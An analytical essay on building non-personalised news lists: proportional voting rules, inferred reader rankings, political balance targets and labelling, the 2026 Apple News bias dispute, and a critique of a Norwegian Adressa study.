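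These guarantees apply to any large enough group with shared tastes, without reference to political leaning. In the earlier example, EJR or PSC would therefore entitle the 40 theatre lovers, outvoted by 60 football fans, to four slots.

### Estimating the votes of silent readers

STV needs a ranking from every user to give them all an equal voice, but no one will rank 1,000 news stories a day, so Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the rankings. For news, they used the Adressa dataset, which covers three months of 2017 and 48,486 stories. It records how long each of 3.1 million readers spent on each story they opened. They had already turned these times into ratings from 1 to 5.

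They predicted the missing ratings by matrix factorisation. Imagine a table with a row for each reader and a column for each story, in which most cells are empty. The method gives every reader u a short list of numbers, x, and every story i another list of the same length, y. The predicted rating comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

predicted rating = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_Z y_Z.

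For example, if a reader has the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a story has the numbers 1.5 and 2, the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, although one might end up tracking an interest in football. The computer adjusts them until the predictions fit the known ratings closely, with a penalty for large numbers. Readers with similar histories get similar numbers, so one reader's ratings help predict another's.

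The typical error (root mean square) was 0.87 points, against 0.97 for a related method. Guessing 3 every time would give an error of about 1.4, because the ratings divide each reader's results into fifths. The predictions are clearly better than that, but an error of nearly a point on a five-point scale can easily reorder stories that a reader likes about equally. The check covers only stories that people opened. Predictions for the stories they ignored, which make up most of each ranking, could be worse.

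This approach did not work for Twitter, where hashtags change constantly and only 21% of the tweets in the data had any likes or retweets. Chakraborty and colleagues instead inferred users' interests from the accounts they follow. Twitter users can sort accounts into named lists, and earlier researchers had used those names to identify thousands of experts on narrow topics. Someone who follows several experts on a topic is probably interested in it, and a hashtag that several of those experts use probably belongs to it. The researchers scored each user's interest in each hashtag by comparing the user's topics with the hashtag's. They then moved any hashtag the user had posted during the round to the top of that user's ranking.

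To test the estimates, ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 rounds. Their rankings agreed with the estimates on about 85% of pairs, for an average Kendall's rank correlation of 0.702, where 1 means an identical order and −1 means the reverse. The researchers compare this with 0.317 for random orderings, which is puzzling because random orderings should average close to 0. A bigger limitation is that the volunteers were active Twitter users, whereas the method matters most for silent ones. It is also hard to infer a person's opinion on a topic from their interest in it. For example, someone who follows a dozen political reporters may well want political news but hate a particular slogan.

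### The experiment on Twitter and Adressa

Chakraborty and colleagues then ran elections with the estimated rankings. On Twitter, they held one for every 15 minutes of July 2017. The candidates were the 1,000 hashtags whose use had risen most since the previous round, and the voters were a random 2% of the 15 million users, or about 300,000 people. On Adressa, they held one for each day of February and March 2017, with the 1,000 most-clicked stories as candidates and all the readers in the dataset as voters.

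They applied two voting rules to the estimated rankings, STV and SNTV, which counts only first choices. For comparison, they also produced lists from actual activity, using weighted voting, which counted every action, including repeated actions by the same person, and ordinary plurality, which counted one vote per participant. For Twitter, they also included the site's own trending topics in the comparison.

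A user counted as satisfied if the list included at least one of their top ten choices. A random list of ten would satisfy about 10% of users. STV satisfied more than 70%, and none of the lists based on actual activity reached 50%. An item counted as disliked by a user if it was in the bottom tenth of that user's ranking. On average, about 25% of users disliked each hashtag chosen by weighted voting, more than the 10% expected from random picks. The figure was around 5% for ordinary plurality and for Twitter's own trends, and almost zero for STV. Results on Adressa were similar, with weighted voting again at 25% and STV below 5%.

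Most of the improvement in satisfaction seems to come from the estimated votes rather than from STV. Counting first choices in the estimated rankings also satisfied more than 70% of Twitter users, while counting only active users' first choices satisfied fewer than 50%. The two rules that used estimated rankings had about half of their hashtags in common. STV's transfers may still matter, especially for groups that split their first choices, but these totals do not show it.

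The comparison also favours the estimated rankings, because Chakraborty and colleagues used those rankings both to choose the lists and to judge them. If the estimates are wrong about what silent users want, the satisfaction scores are wrong too, and the researchers did not ask those users whether they preferred the new lists.

The study measured one kind of bias by comparing the age, sex and race of the people who posted each hashtag with those of Twitter's American users as a whole. STV chose the least skewed hashtags. With almost every other method, women were under-represented among the users of more than 40% of the chosen hashtags, while men were under-represented for only about 15%. Under STV the two figures were nearly equal. STV used no demographic data, but hashtags with a skewed following tended to rank low in most people's estimated preferences.

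The people posting a set of hashtags could match the population in age, sex and race even if every hashtag attacked the same party, so a demographic match does not show political balance. Chakraborty and colleagues noted that STV left out partisan insults that had won under simpler counts, but they did not measure the political leaning of the lists.

### Guesswork, cost and manipulation

The most serious objection to this approach is that the platform invents most of the votes. One reply is that counting only the votes cast also involves a guess, since it treats the few active readers as representative of everyone. Predicted votes at least use some information about each absent reader. But they also give the platform a lot of discretion, because changing the prediction model can change the winners even if no reader changes their mind.

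Another option is to collect better votes by controlling which items each person sees and votes on. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) presents methods that do this and work with partial ballots. They were designed for sites such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements. Their guarantees fail for items that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them, which is a serious weakness for breaking news. News readers' ballots also cover a much smaller share of the items. In 18 Polis datasets examined in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), participants saw 18.2% of the statements on average, while someone who reads ten of Adressa's roughly 2,000 daily candidates has covered 0.5%.

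Computing time is a smaller problem. In the worst case, the number of steps STV needs grows with n × m × (m − k), for n voters, m candidates and k slots. With 300,000 voters, 1,000 candidates and ten slots, that is about 300 billion steps, and using all 15 million Twitter users would take 50 times as many. Sampling loses little accuracy. A group that makes up 10% of users will usually make up between 9.9% and 10.1% of a random sample of 300,000 voters.

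Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe are both NP-hard, so no known method finds the best list quickly in every case. In *Modeling Representation of Minorities Under Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2016), standard optimisation software could handle Chamberlin-Courant, but most of the Monroe elections were too complex to solve in a reasonable time. Platforms can instead use shortcuts that add one article at a time. For Chamberlin-Courant, such a shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, which is the best guarantee known according to *DiRe Committee* (Relia, 2021). Proportional approval voting is also NP-hard, but a platform that only wants EJR does not need it, because *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gives a faster method.

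Chakraborty and colleagues argue that manipulating a list of ten topics to include a chosen one would take about one-eleventh of all accounts, or some 1.4 million in their Twitter data. They also cite a proof that working out how to manipulate STV is NP-hard, though this concerns only the worst case. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) tested millions of single-winner elections and found that a computer could almost always quickly find a successful manipulation by one voter or show that none existed. A lone voter could rarely change a large election, but a coalition of about √n voters had roughly an even chance of getting a randomly chosen candidate elected.

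The square root of 15 million is about 3,900. Walsh's simulated elections were much smaller and had one winner, so this figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that an attacker could often win a slot with fewer than the 1.4 million accounts that would guarantee one. Estimating votes also gives attackers a new way to interfere. If every account has an equal voice, a fake account gets a vote without posting anything, and its owner can shape that vote by choosing whom it follows. A platform would have to screen out fake accounts before counting votes.

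Under STV, extra support can also make a winner lose, even when nobody cheats. Aziz and Lee give an example with one slot and 100 voters, in which a has 35 first choices, b has 32 and c has 33. Candidate b drops out, its votes split evenly, and a beats c by 51 to 49. But if two of c's supporters move a up to first place, c has 31 votes and drops out instead. Most of its votes then go to b, which beats a by 60 to 40.

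A publisher would have reason to complain if its article fell off a list because more people preferred it. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) looked for such anomalies in 1,079 real elections and found each type in roughly 1% to 4% of them. The rate for news lists could be quite different, because STV may have to eliminate hundreds of articles before it fills ten slots. Aziz and Lee's rule avoids some of these anomalies and still satisfies PSC. It first counts each voter's top choice, then the top two, then the top three, and elects a candidate whenever one reaches the quota.

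## What counts as a politically balanced list

Proportional voting rules don't use political labels, so a platform that wants a politically balanced list must separately choose the split it is aiming for, called its balance target. People who complain of bias often have a target in mind without stating it. In *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), AllSides, an American company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, calls the aggregator RealClearPolitics balanced because 32% of its articles came from outlets on the left and 35% from outlets on the right. AllSides' standard here, equal numbers from each side, is one of several.

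### One list, five targets

Suppose a site's audience is 60% left-leaning and 40% right-leaning, as in the running example, but the country voted 40% for the left and 60% for the right. On one day, publishers published 160 left-leaning articles and 40 right-leaning ones. The site's list has six left-leaning articles and four right-leaning ones.

| Target | Left/right split required | The 6/4 list |
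|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5/5 | One left-leaning article too many |
| Shares of the electorate | 4/6 | Two left-leaning articles too many |
| Shares of the audience | 6/4 | Passes |
| Shares of what publishers put out | 8/2 | Two left-leaning articles too few |
| Due weight | Depends on the day's news | The labels alone cannot settle it |

Equal shares are the easiest target to explain and check, because nobody has to measure an electorate or an audience. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, connect equal representation with deliberative democracy, where citizens are meant to test their opinions against opposing ones. The difficulty is deciding how many sides there are. If three parties have 50%, 40% and 10% of the vote, equal shares give the smallest party a third of the list. A list can also meet the target with no articles from the left or the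 right, as when it consists of ten reports from a news agency rated as centrist. Someone who wanted to hear from both sides would probably not consider that list balanced.

Vote shares come from a public count that neither the platform nor its busiest readers can change. Vrijenhoek and colleagues associate matching coverage to vote shares with participatory democracy, which calls for the main viewpoints in society to appear in proportion. But votes are a crude guide to opinion on any one subject, since many people disagree with the party they vote for, and non-voters are not counted at all. A party that has just lost badly would also lose coverage when the public might most want to hear its criticism of the winner.

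The audience's own split comes closest to user fairness, but it is the hardest target for a platform to determine without collecting data on its users' politics, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The target can also change as readers leave. If a fifth of the 40 right-leaning readers leave because the list annoys them, 32 of the remaining 92 readers are right-leaning, and their share of a ten-item list falls from 4 items to about 3.5. A platform could lose most of the readers on one side while still meeting its target.

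Comparing the list with the pool of articles publishers put out isolates the platform's contribution. If an editor chose articles without regard to politics, the selection would match the pool on average, so a large gap needs explaining. However, a publisher could gain slots by producing more articles, and the platform often controls which publishers are in the pool. *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* (Tani, 2026) reported that the Daily Mail complained to British regulators about being kept out of Apple News in the UK, and that Apple then reversed its decision. While the Mail was excluded, a comparison with the pool could not have detected its absence.

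Due weight comes from broadcasting. Ofcom, the British regulator, requires broadcast news to be duly impartial, and defines "due" in its code as appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters need not divide time equally between all views. At elections it expects them to consider the parties' past and current support, which makes the electorate's shares one factor among several. Due weight avoids false balance, such as giving a well-established finding and its denial five articles each. It also lets a scandal in one party dominate a day's news without requiring the editor to find a matching scandal in the other. But someone has to judge what is well established and what matters, and critics who distrust the editors will distrust that judgement too.

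None of the five targets gives extra room to people whom the news usually ignores, a goal that Vrijenhoek and colleagues derive from critical theories of democracy. They hold that no model of democracy is inherently better than the others and that each media company should choose one that fits its mission. A company that follows this advice can defend its target only by defending its mission, and two honest companies may end up with quite different lists.

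### How to tell which way an article leans

Every target except due weight needs a political label for each article. The simplest method is to give each article its publisher's label. AllSides rates outlets on a five-point scale from left to right, using blind surveys, in which people of different politics judge articles without knowing the source, and reviews by a panel drawn from left, centre and right. Once the ratings exist, labelling articles this way takes little work, and readers can look up the ratings.

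But a publisher's rating can be a poor guide to an article. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025), AllSides' audit of the app, lists the six Top Stories of 6 October 2025. The two from outlets rated as leaning left were an NBC report on a judge blocking the deployment of the National Guard to Portland and a CNN report on the Nobel Prize in medicine. Ratings also change. AllSides moved The Guardian from "lean left" to "left" in 2024, although this doesn't affect counts that combine the two categories.

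Word lists label an article by its own wording. American conservatives, for example, tend to say "death tax" where liberals say "estate tax", so an article that often uses the first phrase probably leans right. Mondal and colleagues used this kind of label for their Norwegian data. The method fails when a left-leaning columnist quotes opponents at length to attack them, and a short, neutrally worded report contains few of the listed words. The lists also go out of date as the parties' vocabulary changes.

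A classifier is a program that learns from articles people have labelled, so it can use much more than a fixed list of words. But if most of the right-leaning examples come from two newspapers, it may learn to recognise their house style and then mislabel a third newspaper. Testing would reveal this only if it included publishers absent from the training data.

Platforms can instead ask a large language model to read the article and judge its leaning. A good model can usually tell a quotation from an endorsement. But its answer may depend on how the platform words the question, and the model may have a political bias, which would push every label in the same direction. Checking a sample of its labels against labels from people on both sides would help, if those people agree with one another.

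Labels can also come from the audience, so that an article counts as right-leaning if mostly conservatives read or share it. This method requires no judgement about the text, but it measures an article's appeal instead of its content. A dry, accurate report on a Republican scandal may be labelled left-leaning because mostly Democrats share it. Audience labels and outlet labels can also lead to very different lists. According to the Pew Research Center (2025), Republicans get their news from a fairly concentrated group of sources, with Fox News well ahead of the others. A list with four articles from small conservative magazines could therefore meet a target based on outlets but contain little that most Republicans normally read.

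Random labeling errors make lopsided lists look more balanced than they are. Suppose a method gives one article in five the opposite label, and is equally likely to do so for either side. On average, a list of ten left-leaning articles will then appear to have eight from the left and two from the right, and a list that is really 8/2 will look like 6.8/3.2. If the method mislabels one side more often than the other, it can also make a balanced list look lopsided.

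### The same ten articles in a different order

A list can contain five articles from each side and still give one side most of the attention, because people look at the top more than the bottom. Researchers often allow for this with a logarithmic discount, which gives the article in position i a weight of

1 ÷ log₂(i + 1).

The first article gets a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. The weights for all ten positions add up to 4.54. If the five left-leaning articles are on top, their weights add up to 2.95, so they get 65% of the attention and the five right-leaning articles get 35%.

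Alternating the two sides reduces the gap but does not close it, because the side that goes first still gets 55%. An almost exact split would require giving one side positions 1, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which would look odd to anyone who did not know the formula. Switching which side goes first each day is simpler, though someone who visits once will see only one version.

The discount is a convention, and real readers may behave differently. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured about 1.09 times as many clicks for each place up the list. At that rate, the top five articles get 61% of the clicks, so the formula may somewhat exaggerate the effect of position. On a phone, the drop can be much steeper. When Bandy and Diakopoulos studied Apple News, the iPhone's news widget showed only the first two Top Stories and the first two Trending Stories, so lower stories had no weight for people who looked only at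 the widget.

### What Apple's editors choose

The 2026 dispute over Apple News involved most of these choices. It began with counts by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, and much of the argument since has been about whether the Center was counting a list that everyone sees.

Apple tells users that the app's Top Stories "appear the same for everyone" and can include headlines from publishers they have blocked. Its editors choose these stories and, according to another Apple help page, vet each one for quality and accuracy. The "For You" section, by contrast, depends on what a user reads and follows.

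It is less clear whether editors or an algorithm select Trending Stories. Weinzierl and Mastrine attribute the selection to Apple's editors, while Bandy and Diakopoulos concluded in 2019 that an algorithm makes it. The help page that Weinzierl and Mastrine quote mentions "other groups curated by the Apple News editors", in which blocking does not work, but it does not name Trending Stories. In 2019, blocking a publisher removed its stories from Trending, which suggests that the section was not one of those groups. Apple may have changed the section since. Both teams treat Trending as unpersonalised apart from any blocking.

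This weakens one popular defence of Apple. A spokesperson told Fox Business (*Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*) that the app carries more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News and the New York Post, and that users can choose which to follow. Tani also objected that the app looks different for each user. These points are true of the app as a whole, but following Fox News does not put it into Top Stories.

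Personalisation is a better objection to the Center's method. The Center examined the first 20 stories each morning, whereas Weinzierl and Mastrine found about six Top Stories and six Trending Stories a day. A list of 20 therefore probably included stories from personalised sections, which would have depended on the phone's history. Google made a similar complaint about the Center's study of Google News, according to Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*. It objected that the Center had used a single account once a day, although Google News updates constantly and adapts to each user's interests and location.

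### What the counts found

The Center relied on AllSides' ratings for its January count, which found no right-leaning outlets among 620 stories, but some of the Center's labels are hard to explain. According to Fox Business, the 620 stories included 30 from The Athletic, a sports site owned by The New York Times, and 27 pieces of Apple's own content, mostly links to its daily podcast. The Center must have classed all of these as left or centre, since those two categories account for all 620 stories. AllSides left The Athletic unrated in its October audit. Removing all 57 would put the left-leaning share between 68% and 78%, depending on how the Center labelled them, and the right-leaning share would still be zero.

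How the Wall Street Journal is classified matters more. The Center counted the paper's 54 stories as centrist, in line with AllSides' rating of its news pages. Tani calls this a strange choice because the Journal's opinion pages clearly lean right and Apple features them heavily. If all 54 stories counted as right-leaning, the right's share in January would rise from zero to 9%, and the left would still have 71%. That count is probably too generous to the right, since many of the Journal's articles are ordinary news reports, but it shows how much the finding of no right-leaning stories depends on one publisher.

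The Center kept counting after the FTC's letter. NewsBusters, which the Center publishes, reported eight stories from right-leaning outlets among 560 in February (*Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*, 2026) and five in March, all from Fox News (*Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*, 2026). Moon's *60 to 1* (2026) then published the Center's figures for a full year, in which 81 of 6,849 stories from rated outlets came from right-leaning ones.

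Two other organisations have made their own counts. Weinzierl and Mastrine recorded both shared sections at 10 a.m. for two weeks in October 2025, before the controversy. Van Zandt reviewed 100 articles for Media Bias/Fact Check, a website with its own ratings of outlets (*Apple News*, 2021).

| Count | Stories | Left | Centre | Right | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Research Center, January 2026 | 620 | 71% | 29% | 0% | – |
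| Media Research Center, March 2026 | 592 | 73% | 26% | 1% | Left out |
| Media Research Center, one year | 6,849 | 71% | 28% | 1% | Left out |
| Weinzierl and Mastrine, Top Stories | 82 | 54% | 35% | 0% | 11% |
| Weinzierl and Mastrine, Trending Stories | 84 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 37% |
| Van Zandt | 100 | 68% | 20% | 12% | – |

The Center's 71% is closer to AllSides' figures than it looks, because AllSides included unrated outlets in its totals. Without them, about two-thirds of its 166 articles came from the left. The two counts use the same ratings, so it is not surprising that they agree. Van Zandt, whose count is more independent of those ratings, found a similar share on the left but noticeably more on the right. His sample is older, so the difference could come from the ratings, the date or both.

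Sampling in the morning is a limitation. Bandy and Diakopoulos' script checked the app every five minutes for 62 days. It collected 1,268 Top Stories and 3,144 Trending Stories, or about 20 and 51 a day, as Diakopoulos reported in CJR's *Apple News is excluding local newsrooms from its coveted traffic bump* (2019). If the pace is still similar, one look at six stories in each section catches less than a third of the day's Top Stories and about an eighth of its Trending ones. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center told Straight Arrow that checking at other times made no meaningful difference. But Gilman (2026), in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, found Fox News among the Top Stories on 22 March. Fox News could appear very rarely and still be seen once, so a new audit that runs all day would be much more useful than either account.

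Whether Apple's list is balanced depends on what shares it is supposed to match. It clearly matches neither equal shares nor those of the American electorate, unless one counts a great many centrist articles as right-leaning. None of these counts measured the politics of the app's audience. In 2019, though, CJR reported that Fox News dominated Trending Stories and was much rarer in Top Stories. If the algorithm was following readers' interest, many Apple News readers wanted Fox News and the editors were not choosing it. The 2025 audit found a similar difference, with four right-leaning articles in Trending and none in Top Stories, but four articles are too few to rule out chance.

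AppleInsider defends Apple by comparing the list with the pool, arguing that centrist and left-leaning outlets use Apple News more than right-leaning ones do. But David Bozell, the Center's president, told The Washington Times (2026) that Apple has plenty of centre-right outlets to choose from. Neither side has published the pool's make-up. As a rough calculation, if right-leaning outlets supplied 5% of the articles and editors picked at random, the chance of finding none in 82 Top Stories would be 0.95⁸², or about 1.5%. So an uneven pool could fully explain the result only if the right's share was a few per cent at most.

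Due weight gives editors reasons not to pick at random. They may consider some outlets less accurate, or prefer publishers that break more stories. AppleInsider suggests that Apple was avoiding inflammatory coverage during a tense month. That may be a good reason to reject some articles, but it is a less convincing explanation for a near-total absence over a whole year, including stories on subjects such as sport, science and business.

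The Center has also started counting by tone. *49 of 96 Trump Headlines on Apple News Were Negative, 0 Positive* (Cornelio, 2026) reports a November tally of headlines about the president. This improves on counting outlets because it looks at the stories themselves, but a headline can be negative because the event was bad for Trump. To show bias, the Center would have to compare the tally with the headlines available that day, or with Apple's treatment of other presidents in similar circumstances.

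### A law against deception, not imbalance

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, conceded in his February letter that the agency is "not the speech police" and cannot require Apple to curate news according to any ideology. His theory was that Apple may be deceiving or unfairly harming its customers. Proving deception requires finding a promise that Apple's choices contradict, or showing that readers reasonably expected no political favouritism and that Apple failed to disclose it.

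Gilman, a legal scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, found no promise of neutrality in Apple's terms of service. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the terms offer the content "as is" and direct dissatisfied users to stop using it. Outside the terms, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in 2018 that human curation was not intended to be political, as Bandy and Diakopoulos note. That remark described Apple's intentions and would be hard to read as a promise of any particular split.

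An unfairness claim requires, among other things, a harm that readers cannot reasonably avoid. The Cato Institute points out that readers can open another app, which is a strong answer. Apple News has an advantage because it comes preinstalled, but that doesn't stop anyone from reading Fox News. Gilman thinks a case could succeed in theory if Apple's advertising had made specific claims that its choices contradicted, but sees no sign of that.

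The First Amendment also limits a state's power to require balance. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from candidates it had criticised. Gilman relies on this ruling and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media. He says the Court struck those laws down, but it actually returned both cases to the lower courts. The majority reasoned that a platform's choice and arrangement of posts can be protected expression, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. It did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The case for protecting a list that editors choose, like Top Stories, is therefore stronger than the case for protecting an automatic "most read" list.

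American broadcasters once had a duty closer to what Apple's critics want. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views, though not to give each side equal time. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce, a justification that is hard to extend to apps.

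Ferguson's letter announced no formal investigation and cited no violation of a statute or of Apple's terms, as the R Street Institute's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police* points out, but pressure can work without either. A week later, the office of Senator Blackburn (2026), a Tennessee Republican, published a letter in which she asked Apple to explain the roles of editors and algorithms and to hand over its data on how stories were distributed across the political spectrum. Those data would answer several of the open questions about the counts. On 2 December, Bozell asked Ferguson to send Apple a second warning and open a formal investigation, as Loranger (2026) reported in *MRC Urges FTC To Open Formal Investigation Into Apple News Bias*.

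### Facebook's Trending list in 2016

Facebook faced a similar dispute a decade earlier. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported a former contractor's claims that curators had kept conservative news out of Facebook's Trending panel, and Republican senator John Thune demanded an explanation. Facebook replied that its curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates and that it had found no systematic bias, though it could not rule out isolated cases. Equal approval rates preserve the balance of the pool from which topics are chosen, so this answer would not have satisfied anyone who wanted equal shares of conservative and liberal topics.

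That August, Facebook dismissed the curators and relied more on software. Within days the panel promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Dismissing the curators had removed one source of suspicion, but also the people best placed to catch a hoax. The panel was partly personalised until January 2017, when Facebook began to show the same topics to everyone in a region. Facebook closed the panel in 2018.

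### The case against aiming for balance

Some people think a platform should not pursue political balance. Gilman doubts that neutrality has a clear meaning for a news app and argues that readers come for its selection of stories. A newspaper with a strong editorial line may serve its readers well, and those who dislike it can buy another. Others worry that balance will hurt accuracy. An editor who needs a fifth right-leaning article by noon may have to choose a weak one, and the same can happen with left-leaning articles.

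A target also gives politicians something to fight over. Whoever controls the labels can change the result without changing the list, as the example of The Wall Street Journal shows. Tech Policy Press points out that the FTC has used one organisation's research on media bias to put pressure on Apple while investigating other organisations that do such research. If Apple adopted a quota based on outside ratings, politicians would have an obvious reason to put pressure on the raters too.

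Supporters of balance reply that any shared list will have some political split, and that refusing to measure it leaves it to habit or the most active readers. Bozell told The Washington Times that companies that preload a news app owe users "a fairer presentation". His argument has some force as a matter of editorial responsibility, since many people see Top Stories without having chosen Apple as their editor, but it does not follow that the government should enforce that responsibility. Even the Cato Institute, which rejects any legal duty, concedes that Apple might serve its customers better by including more conservative viewpoints.

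A platform could reasonably use a target as an alarm instead of a quota. If the list stayed far from the target for months, editors would have to look for the cause, but they would not have to fill a slot on any given day to meet it. Publishing the target and the results would let outsiders check them. But under Ferguson's theory, regulators could accuse a company that publicly commits to balance of breaking its promise, so it is safer to promise nothing. So the legal pressure on Apple gives other platforms a reason to keep their targets private.

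## A test of six voting rules on Norwegian news readers

Voting rules ignore political labels, and balance targets don't take readers' wishes into account, so a list can represent readers well but be politically unbalanced, or the reverse. In *Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations (Student Abstract)*, a two-page paper from the 2021 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Mondal and colleagues scored the same lists on both measures, using data from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen. They concluded that voting rules serve readers well but leave the list politically biased. The paper was meant to set out the problem and its evidence is thin, but nobody else seems to have measured both on the same news lists.

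### From reading times to votes

The study covers 865 articles and 63,260 anonymous readers, but it is unclear what period they come from. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's *Adressa Dataset* page lists a one-week release with 923 articles and 15,514 readers, and a larger release covering ten weeks. Mondal and colleagues kept only articles whose text was publicly available, which could explain why they have slightly fewer articles than the one-week release, but not why they have about four times as many readers. The period matters because a real most-read list ranks stories from a single day or even a single hour. If the 865 articles came from several weeks, most of them would never have been candidates for the same list.

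Like Chakraborty and colleagues, the researchers divided the time a reader spent on an article by the average for everyone who opened it. They then rescaled each reader's scores to run from 1 to 10, instead of sorting them into fifths, so that slow readers would not outweigh fast ones. This is crude for people who read little. If someone opened only two articles, one presumably gets a 1 and the other a 10, even if the reading times were nearly equal. The lowest score also goes to an article the reader chose to open, even though they might not choose to open most of the other 863.

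A table of 63,260 readers and 865 articles has almost 55 million cells. If each reader opened 20 articles, about 2% of the cells would hold a recorded score. Mondal and colleagues estimated the missing scores by matrix factorisation, the method Chakraborty and colleagues had used on the same newspaper's readers. They trained the model for about 2,500 rounds, until its error hardly changed, but they do not report how well it predicted scores it was not trained on.

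The completed table served as the ballots for one ten-winner election under each rule. The paper does not name the shortcuts used for Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe, whose best lists are hard to compute exactly.

### The results

To measure user fairness, the researchers compared each list with every reader's ten highest-scoring articles:

satisfaction = (1/n) × Σ |W ∩ Top10(u)| ÷ 10, summed over all n readers.

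A reader who finds eight of their own top ten on the list W contributes 0.8, and the satisfaction score is the average over all readers. A random list of ten would score about 0.012.

For organisational fairness, they counted words they associated with the left (L) and with the right (R) in the ten chosen articles, and calculated

Bias = (−L + ρR) ÷ (L + ρR).

Here ρ (rho) is the time the whole audience spent on left-labelled articles divided by the time it spent on right-labelled ones, which came to 1.423. The score runs from −1, when all the counted words are left-associated, to +1, when all are right-associated. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of left to right words on each list:

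L/R = ρ × (1 − Bias) ÷ (1 + Bias).

| Rule | Satisfaction | Bias | L/R | Left-associated words per 100 counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV | 0.894 | −0.117 | 1.80 | 64 |
| Chamberlin-Courant | 0.883 | −0.169 | 2.00 | 67 |
| SNTV | 0.878 | −0.115 | 1.79 | 64 |
| Bloc | 0.856 | −0.240 | 2.32 | 70 |
| Monroe | 0.825 | −0.103 | 1.75 | 64 |
| k-Borda | 0.800 | 0.033 | 1.33 | 57 |

Mondal and colleagues describe the satisfaction scores as good and the bias scores as high. They blame the bias on voting rules ignoring the articles' content, but all six rules do this, including k-Borda, whose list had a bias score very close to zero.

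### Zero is not an equal split

A bias of zero means L = ρR, or 1.423 left-associated words for every right-associated one. That is 59 left-associated words in every 100, so the target is the audience's own split. A list with equal numbers of both scores

(1.423 − 1) ÷ (1.423 + 1) = +0.175,

which is further from zero than any of the six lists except bloc voting's. The k-Borda list counts as slightly right-biased even though it has a third more left-associated words than right-associated ones. A platform aiming for equal shares would conclude from the same counts that all six lists lean left.

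The gaps are also smaller than the word "high" suggests. If word counts tracked articles perfectly, the bloc list would have about one extra left-leaning article out of ten, and the STV list about half an extra article. Whether that is unacceptable depends on the platform, and the paper sets no threshold.

Defining the audience's split by reading time gives heavy readers more say. Someone who reads for an hour a day affects ρ six times as much as someone who reads for ten minutes. This choice is odd because the study's idea of user fairness comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who wanted every user to count equally.

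The units also don't match, because ρ is based on the time spent on whole articles, while L and R are counts of individual words. Suppose every left-labelled article contains four left-associated words and one right-associated word, and every right-labelled article contains two right-associated words and one left-associated word. A list that divides its articles exactly as readers divide their time would then have an L/R of 1.96 and a bias of −0.157, so it would look more biased than the STV list.

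The researchers could have checked for this by calculating the bias of all 865 articles together, or of the ten most-read ones. Without such a baseline, it is unclear whether the negative scores come from the voting rules, the newspaper's output or the formula itself.

### Are the words political?

To find the words, Mondal and colleagues started with articles from two national newspapers, Klassekampen, which they class as left, and Aftenposten, which they class as right. They added articles about prominent politicians from each side, then selected words by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If x and y are the two things,

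PMI(x, y) = log [P(x and y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))].

The paper lists 13 words for each side. The left-associated words include the Norwegian for "opponent", "scores", "countered", "the devils", "red", "boss", "problem" and "again". Several of these are common in sports reporting, and "the Red Devils" is Manchester United's nickname in both Norwegian and English. None of the 13 left-associated words is the name of a left-wing party or politician.

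The right-associated words are slightly more political. They include "Erna" and "Siv", the first names of Norway's prime minister and finance minister in early 2017, when the newspaper's data were collected. Counting these names makes routine reporting on the government look right-leaning, even when it is critical. Another is "høyre", which is the name of the Conservative Party but also the ordinary word for the direction "right". Most of the other words, such as "reason", "background", "baptised" and "defensive", have no obvious political meaning.

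Adresseavisen is published in Trondheim, home of Rosenborg, one of Norway's most successful football clubs. A match report that mentions an opponent who scores again could easily count as left-biased. If football is popular with the paper's readers, any rule that picks popular articles may seem to lean left. The same problem affects ρ, which may partly measure how much time people spend on the sports pages. The researchers acknowledge that suitable labelled material in Norwegian would make better methods possible.

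### What the satisfaction score rewards

If we count each reader's top ten as the articles they approve, the satisfaction score is total approval divided by 10n, so it has the same weakness as total approval. In the running example, the 10/0 list scores 0.60 and the 6/4 list only 0.52.

In the table, three rules have higher satisfaction scores than bloc voting, which is impossible on this measure. Each article on a list adds to the score once for every reader who has it in their top ten. The best possible list is therefore the ten articles that appear in the most top tens, which are the ones bloc voting selects.

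So the stated methods cannot have produced both the lists and the satisfaction scores from the same rankings. One possible explanation is that the elections and the satisfaction scores used different tables. According to the paper, both used a table that combines recorded and predicted scores, but the notes Mondal and colleagues published with their code describe the input to the elections as the predicted table. If that table replaced the recorded scores with predictions, some readers' top tens would have changed between the vote and the evaluation. A programming error could also explain the mismatch. In either case, STV's lead of 0.038 over bloc voting is not evidence that STV represents readers better.

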